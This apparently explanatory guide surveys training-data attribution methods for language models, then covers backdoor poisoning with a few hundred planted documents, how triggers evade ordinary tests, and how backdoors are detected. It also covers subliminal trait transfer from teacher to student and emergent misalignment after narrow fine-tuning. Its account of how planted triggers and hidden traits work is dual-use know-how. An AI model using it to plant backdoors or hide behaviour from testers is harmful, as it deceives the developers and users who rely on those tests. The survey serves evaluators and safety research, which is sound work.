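- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. A sharp curve means that the training data hold a weight firmly in place. The inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the effect of a document on such weights and increases its effect on weights that the data hold loosely.

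Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which are its estimates in minutes for a ferry crossing and a tram ride. Seven training documents give 10 minutes for the ferry and one gives 18. Two documents give times for the tram, 4 and 12 minutes. If the loss for each document is half the squared error, training sets each weight to the average, so a = 11 and b = 8. The model's estimate for the whole journey is therefore 19 minutes, while the correct answer is 14.

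The loss on the correct answer is ½(a + b − 14)², or 12.5, and its gradient is 5 for each weight. Since eight of the ten documents concern a and two concern b, the Hessian has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has 1.25 and 5. The two misleading documents then score as follows:

| Document | Training gradient | Product of gradients without H⁻¹ | Influence | Predicted change in loss if removed | Actual change |
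|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry, 18 minutes | (−7, 0) | −35 | −43.75 | −4.4 | −4.5 |
| Tram, 12 minutes | (0, −4) | −20 | −100 | −10 | −12 |

The tram document does more damage than the ferry document because only one other document helps to set the weight it affects. The formula ranks the two correctly, though it underestimates both effects. Without the Hessian, it would rank the ferry document first because that document's error is larger.

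### What goes wrong in large models

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain that the formula is well defined only under assumptions that neural networks usually violate. Several problems arise:

- The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The standard repairs change the quantity that the formula estimates.
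- A 7-billion-parameter model's Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it. K-FAC builds it from much smaller matrices for each layer, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and gradient similarity leaves it out.
- The formula treats documents one at a time. If 100 documents state the same fact, removing any one may do nothing, while removing them all may erase the fact.
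- Retraining involves chance. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and that difference may be larger than the effect of one document.

Some newer methods avoid the assumption about the minimum by following a document's effect through the recorded steps of training. But most are derived for simple gradient descent, while developers nearly always use an optimiser called AdamW, which scales each weight's updates using earlier gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrected this mismatch and compared the estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate tested, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but at a higher learning rate only from 0.16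 to 0.28. The remaining error also grew with the number of later training steps, so documents from early in pretraining are probably the hardest to trace.

The computation required is a further obstacle. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking every document in a pretraining corpus for one query takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

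### Finding the documents that state a fact

Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to two of Cohere's models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential training documents. They found it for 55 percent of 40 factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. Some answers may have been missing from the sample of training data, which contained only 2.5 billion tokens. The larger model's questions were also more obscure, such as the year a particular library opened.

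The study also left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models generated the answers. An evaluator who used this set-up to trace a fault introduced by fine-tuning would still get a ranked list of pretraining documents, none of which caused it.

Plain keyword search has often done better than influence methods. BM25, a standard keyword method, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies, from 2022 and 2025, in which BM25 beat influence methods at finding documents that state a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that which method does better depends on the data. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so they knew which documents had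 taught each fact.

TRAK, an influence method, found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10 percent when each had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent with the same change. When the team added irrelevant documents phrased like the queries, TRAK found almost nothing. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

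Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the methods score documents. Only a few tokens state the fact, but the methods average over the whole text. The usual loss also gives those tokens too little weight, because its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the token. If the model predicts a token with 99 percent confidence, perhaps because it has learned the fact well, that token keeps only 1 percent of its weight. Removing this factor and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

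### A controlled test

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that checks whether a model learned something from particular documents. They split a corpus into sentences with a certain property and sentences without it, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. They kept the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these items, they ranked about 5 million training sentences by influence and checked how many of the top ten had the property.

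The properties were four points of English grammar and a set of facts about the world. The models resembled GPT-2 and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each ranking used the difference between a sentence's influence on the correct version of a test item and its influence on an incorrect version. The table gives the results for the models trained on the most data:

| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Highest share of the top ten with the property | BM25 |
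|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
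| Facts, Wikipedia | The same | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four points of grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Ten sentences chosen at random would almost never include one that supports a particular fact, so even 26 percent means the scores are informative. But most of the top-ranked sentences still didn't contain the fact.

The ranking method explains much of BM25's poor result on facts, which seems to conflict with the earlier studies. The two versions of a fact differ only in the answer, so the difference between their BM25 scores mostly reflects mentions of "France" or "Germany". BM25 improved substantially when the team ranked sentences by the correct version alone. For reflexives and words that need a negative, however, the influence methods needed both versions. Sindlinger and colleagues note that such pairs are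 rarely available in practice. An evaluator investigating a wrong answer is more likely than most to have one, because the answer key supplies the correct version.

Facts were also harder to remove from the training data than grammar. When the relevant sentences were deleted, the largest model's accuracy on words that need a negative fell from 86 to 54 percent, close to chance. Deleting every sentence that the filter linked to a fact lowered accuracy on facts by less than 4 points. The full model trained on the mixed corpus had learned roughly 113 facts, and only 52 of them disappeared. The rest may have survived because the filter missed some sentences or because the model inferred the answers from related text.

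The study used small models and one training run per condition, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. The design is still a much better check than judging whether the top documents look relevant, because it first establishes that the model depends on the documents the method has to find.

### Influential documents that don't contain the answer

Defenders of influence functions reply that a document can shape an answer without stating it, just as a pupil can learn to calculate a slope from one worked example and then solve a problem with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern in arithmetic and algebra questions. The answers hardly ever appeared among the 500 most influential documents, but explanations or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents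 that were influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others.

Sindlinger and colleagues similarly found that a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19 percent mentioned both. About 22 percent of these sentences were less convincing as evidence because they were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23". The team attributes these fragments to a scaling step that favours very short texts.

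Almost any document can look indirectly relevant after the fact, which weakens the defence, but retraining can test whether it is relevant. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia and ranked the training sentences by influence on each of 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside every sentence that contained it, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, and retrained the models without them.

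For all 15 phenomena and in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences selected by BM25 lowered accuracy less. Accuracy on one phenomenon fell by a median of only 0.3 points when the sentences selected for another were removed. This is strong evidence that influence scores can find useful documents that a search for the phenomenon would miss. However, the largest losses were generally on phenomena the models had barely learned, and the experiment tested large groups of sentences, not single ones.

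Retraining experiments have supported the method less well for behaviour learned in fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples that made four models most or least likely to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted those examples, which again made up about 2.5 percent of the data, or doubled their weight. Neither change reliably moved the behaviour in the predicted direction.

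A test of refusing harmful requests gave similar results. Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly encouraged refusal slightly lowered one model's HarmBench score instead of raising it, from 0.841 to 0.816. Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly discouraged refusal slightly raised the score, to 0.863.

Rewriting the selected examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the responses in the "encouraging" examples with ones that complied with harmful requests, the score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when they rewrote random examples. Influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite to change the model's behaviour. But this doesn't show that the original responses had caused the behaviour, because the new responses teach the model something that wasn't in the original data.

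The two studies differ in ways that may explain their results. Dai and colleagues trained models from scratch and compared the probabilities of two sentences, which is close to what influence functions estimate. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already answer or decline, and they measured what the models wrote. Because most of the data was still in place, other examples could have taught the same behaviour.

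### When methods disagree

An evaluator might run several methods and check that they select the same documents, hoping to gain confidence in the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned base models and five kinds of task. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words.

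Methods of different types mostly ranked documents differently. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. The team also tested how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same type. Among methods of different types, only the pairing of embeddings and shared words exceeded 65 percent.

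The disagreement was similar across models, so it isn't just noise. The methods seem to measure different kinds of relevance. For example, BM25 often picked up repeated instructions in the prompts, while gradients and embeddings grouped examples with similar structure. The study didn't test which method was right, and agreement between two gradient methods would be weak evidence that either is right, because they share many assumptions.

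Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company accused of training on a harmful document might choose a method that ranks it low. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing the method before seeing any rankings and also reporting results from at least one method of a different type.

### What to write in a test report

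Comparing checkpoints provides evidence of when a fault appeared. A text match is evidence that certain words were in the training data, and a close match in next-word frequencies is evidence that the model reproduces a pattern in its corpus. An influence ranking on its own provides only a list of documents to investigate. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such rankings could lead to unwarranted blame, unfair payments to data owners or the removal of the wrong documents.

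To claim that documents caused a fault, the evaluator has to change them and retrain the model. This is often practical for an adaptation, which uses far less data than pretraining. The hospital's evaluator could remove the 500 highest-ranked adaptation examples and repeat the adaptation several times, then do the same with 500 random examples of similar length and subject removed instead. If the model originally omitted 20 percent of doses, and omits 7 percent without the selected examples but 19 percent without the random ones, the evaluator can report that the selected examples together caused most of the fault in this model. The result doesn't show how much any one example contributed, or that the examples would have the same effect on another base model.

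When a fault began in pretraining, repeating the training is usually too expensive. The evaluator can retrain a smaller model, but should report the result as evidence about that model only. The report should also state the approximation used, how many documents were searched and which training stages they came from, because a document that wasn't searched can't appear in the ranking, however much it contributed to the fault.

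## Influences that inspection of the data misses

An evaluator could read every document in a corpus and still be wrong about the model trained on it. A few hundred documents can teach a model something that nothing else in the corpus suggests. Text written by another model can pass on that model's preferences without mentioning them, and training on one narrow subject can change how a model behaves on others.

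### A fixed number of planted documents

Poisoning means planting documents in a corpus to change how the trained model behaves. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, for example 0.1 percent, which would make large models hard to poison because their corpora are so much larger.

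Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents intended to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

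The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Planting 0.1 percent of the training tokens would have required about 7,000 such documents for a 600-million-parameter model and 155,000 for the largest. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the planted documents in larger datasets.

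The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share in two experiments. In one, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These behaviours are simple, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. A behaviour with many steps might need more documents. Still, anyone who inspects only a small sample of a corpus will probably miss 250 planted documents, since a sample of 0.01 percent would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of including any of them.

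### What later training does to the effect

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training, and later studies differ on how much of a backdoor remains afterwards.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival, with no trigger. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a triggered behaviour survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters and was stronger in the larger ones. The two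 teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so it remains unclear how model size affects what survives. Even so, a developer can't assume that clean post-training has removed the effects of poisoned data.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Attackers usually want a poisoned model to do as well as a clean one on ordinary inputs. Fendley, Staley and colleagues call this "clean performance" in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) and list it among the standard measures of an attack. An attack that does well on this measure leaves benchmark scores almost unchanged. For example, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 percent for the clean version.

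Held-out loss is no more helpful. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects a model's overall quality. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and found that the relative increase on clean text roughly follows

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share of the training tokens, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Overall quality therefore does depend on the share. If a is 1 and C stays the same, 250 bad documents do a twentieth as much damage in a corpus 20 times the size, while Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor would be just as strong. The comparison is rough, because Halder and colleagues used larger shares and no triggers.

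The tester's main difficulty is that the test inputs don't contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one request in 10 million, a test of 10,000 requests has a 0.1 percent chance of including it, and even a test of 3 million would miss it about three times in four. The rule of three still gives a valid bound for ordinary requests, but the bound does not apply to a person who knows the trigger and types it in deliberately.

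Guessing is hopeless for all but the shortest triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible phrases of three tokens.

### Searching the model instead

The National Academies committee wrote in 2023 that attacks through planted web data are "almost impossible to detect". Its example was an adversary who posts pictures of jets online to distort how a model represents jets. Fendley and colleagues distinguish finding the planted data from recognising a poisoned model, which helps in judging the committee's claim.

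Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that planted data survived all 11 defences they applied to a training set, including having another model paraphrase every sample. They recommend supplementing such defences by inspecting the model's internals and auditing the model after training.

Testers have made more progress with the models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three regularities:

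- When the trigger is present, the model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- Poisoned models tend to memorize the planted examples, so a tester can often get fragments of them, including the trigger, out of the model.
- Partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too.

The search is far easier if any one token of a three-token trigger is enough, because the tester then has 100,000 candidates to try instead of 10¹⁵.

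The scanner extracts memorized text from the model, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It can be used without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it is effective with few false positives, though the announcement gives no figures. It requires the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

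Memorization can be a weak signal. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers drew 512 samples from a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The researchers sampled without a prompt, whereas Microsoft's scanner starts from the markers of the model's chat format, so it might have done better.

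The largest trial of trigger searches is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but not the trigger. The most successful method, also the simplest, added each of about 24,000 tokens in turn to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one, only strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

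However, the team had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A tester can realistically do this for a single token by trying a whole vocabulary, but not for longer phrases, because even pairs drawn from the same 24,000 tokens would require about 86 billion outputs. A top ranking can also mean little. In one safety classifier, 97 percent of random tokens changed the verdict, so the trigger hardly stood out. Hughes and colleagues could remove most such false hits by measuring how strongly each token disrupts the link between the behaviour and the model's weights.

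Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find, but related inputs can also set off the behaviour. A model whose trigger was a set of phrases for Joe Biden responded to the names of other American politicians up to 97 percent of the time. A tester who tries one example from each of many categories may therefore find a trigger without guessing it exactly. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal states to work backwards from a known behaviour to the situation that triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

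Once a tester knows the trigger, recognising it inside the model is much easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into simpler features, on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from controls almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not stop the behaviour.

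The committee's judgment is therefore now too strong for short, fixed triggers in language models whose weights the tester can inspect. It still seems about right for triggers that depend on meaning or context, and for commercial models that testers can use only through a service. It may also hold for the committee's own example, since Microsoft has not tried its scanner on models that handle images. *ToxScreen*'s backdoors came from fine-tuning, mostly with a tenth of the examples poisoned, so its success rates may not apply to backdoors planted by a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus.

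Outsiders without access to the model's weights can test the triggers that would matter most to them. A hospital could have the model summarise the same letters with different dates, hospital names and user roles, and look for sudden changes in the summaries. It should also monitor outputs in use, because an unknown trigger would first appear there. Microsoft recommends such monitoring alongside its scanner.

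### Traits in data that doesn't mention them

Planted documents at least contain what they teach. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love, say, wolves, and then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
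2. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", which is the same base model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its replies. In the best setting with the model's standard system prompt (the opening instructions that accompany each request), the student mentioned them in 50.4 percent, an increase that nobody would have predicted from reading the numbers it was trained on.

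The effect weakened when Nief and colleagues tested the same student without the system prompt used in training. The figure fell to 19.9 percent with a different system prompt and to 12.9 percent with none. A tester who used only one prompt could therefore miss an acquired trait. The effect disappeared when the team trained all of the model's weights instead of an adapter, so they call it an artefact of adapters.

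Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared origin of the two models. In a simplified version of the argument, the base model has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that produces the preference. On the number prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jδ, where J gives the sensitivity of each output to each weight. If the student starts at θ₀ and takes one step towards matching those outputs, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η, its weights change by

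Δ = η JᵀJδ, so Δ · δ = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

Overall, the student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's and usually move towards them, even though the prompts concern only numbers. The same change to the weights could have a completely different effect in a model with a different origin.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a shared origin is necessary, using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For each pair of models, they trained many students on a biased teacher's numbers and compared them with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

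| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

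Chance would rarely put more than 5 percent of students in the middle column, so some transfer occurred even between unrelated models. It was usually much weaker than between related models, and the strongest cases often came after training long enough to damage the model's language. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, which contradicts the claim that only adapters produce it.

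Studies of larger models mostly support the original condition that the two models share an origin. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen chat models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) taught one copy of a Qwen model to count letters, then trained another copy on the first copy's answers to unrelated instructions. The second copy became better at counting letters, but a model with a different origin scored 9.5 percent after the same kind of training, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. For numbers and similar data, a shared origin therefore makes transfer much stronger but is not strictly necessary. *Phantom Transfer* used other kinds of data and found that transfer occurred whichever model wrote the data.

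Developers also train students on a teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than its text. When Tang and colleagues did this, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The students trained on their own continuations of ordinary documents, screened for references to bears, so none of the text came from the teacher.

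Inspecting the student may work better than reading its data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits by comparing the student's adapter with directions that represent words in the base model, which requires the weights but not the training data. Anyone with only the finished model can test it for traits the teacher is known to have, using both the system prompt from training and other system prompts.

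### Broad changes after narrow training

In emergent misalignment, a person can understand the training data correctly and still wrongly predict its effect on the model. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A later paper, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), reports that after a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on risky financial data, its share of misaligned answers on a general test rose from 0 to 40.7 percent. Someone who had read that data would have expected bad financial advice and might have tested only for that.

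Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. But a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to details of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to reverse the effect almost immediately, but the researchers then noticed that much of the apparent improvement came from differences in response length.

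Part of the disagreement comes from how misalignment is measured. A judge model typically scores each answer, and answers below a threshold count as misaligned. Suppose 10 of 100 answers score below 30 and another 15 score between 30 and 40. Moving the threshold from 30 to 40 raises the misalignment rate from 10 to 25 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a single rate also can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The effect is real in some models, but a rate from one study doesn't reliably predict how another fine-tuned model will behave.

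Researchers have not settled on an explanation. One idea, reflected in the title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, is that pretraining leaves the model with a representation of a bad character, and narrow training makes the model act more like it. In support of this, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that researchers have found similar directions associated with misalignment in separately fine-tuned models, and that changing a model's internal states along these directions changes its behaviour. It is unclear whether the models also use the same components. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning could predict part of the variation between questions in its scores after fine-tuning.

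Testers should repeat the broad tests after even a narrow fine-tune. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* offers a good design for this. It compares each harmful fine-tune with a harmless one of the same kind, covers eight types of misbehaviour, and reports ability, coherence and refusals separately. Testers should also include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. Dubiński and colleagues tested three methods developers use to prevent emergent misalignment, and found that a model could still pass the standard questions but misbehave when the prompt contained certain cues.

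### What applies to an unlabelled corpus

Only the poisoning results come directly from pretraining. The experiments on subliminal learning and emergent misalignment fine-tuned pretrained models on small datasets in which nearly every example pushed the model in the same direction. A web corpus also contains plenty of insecure code and bad financial advice, but it is mixed with everything else, and these experiments don't show that such a mixture makes a model broadly misaligned. Pretraining data may not prevent emergent misalignment, since all four models from *Alignment Pretraining* became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

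Subliminal learning could matter more as developers add synthetic text to pretraining, but the studies above did not test whether traits pass through such text at that stage. Transfer may be weak, since the models that write the text usually have a different origin from the model in training, and the text is mixed with much other material. However, the poisoning experiments show that a small share of a corpus can have a large effect.

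Developers can prepare for this by recording which model wrote each synthetic document and testing that model for unwanted traits. Such tests give only a partial warning, since Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees. Outside testers have less information, but if a developer's European Union summary names the models that wrote its synthetic data, they can check whether the new model shares those models' known faults.
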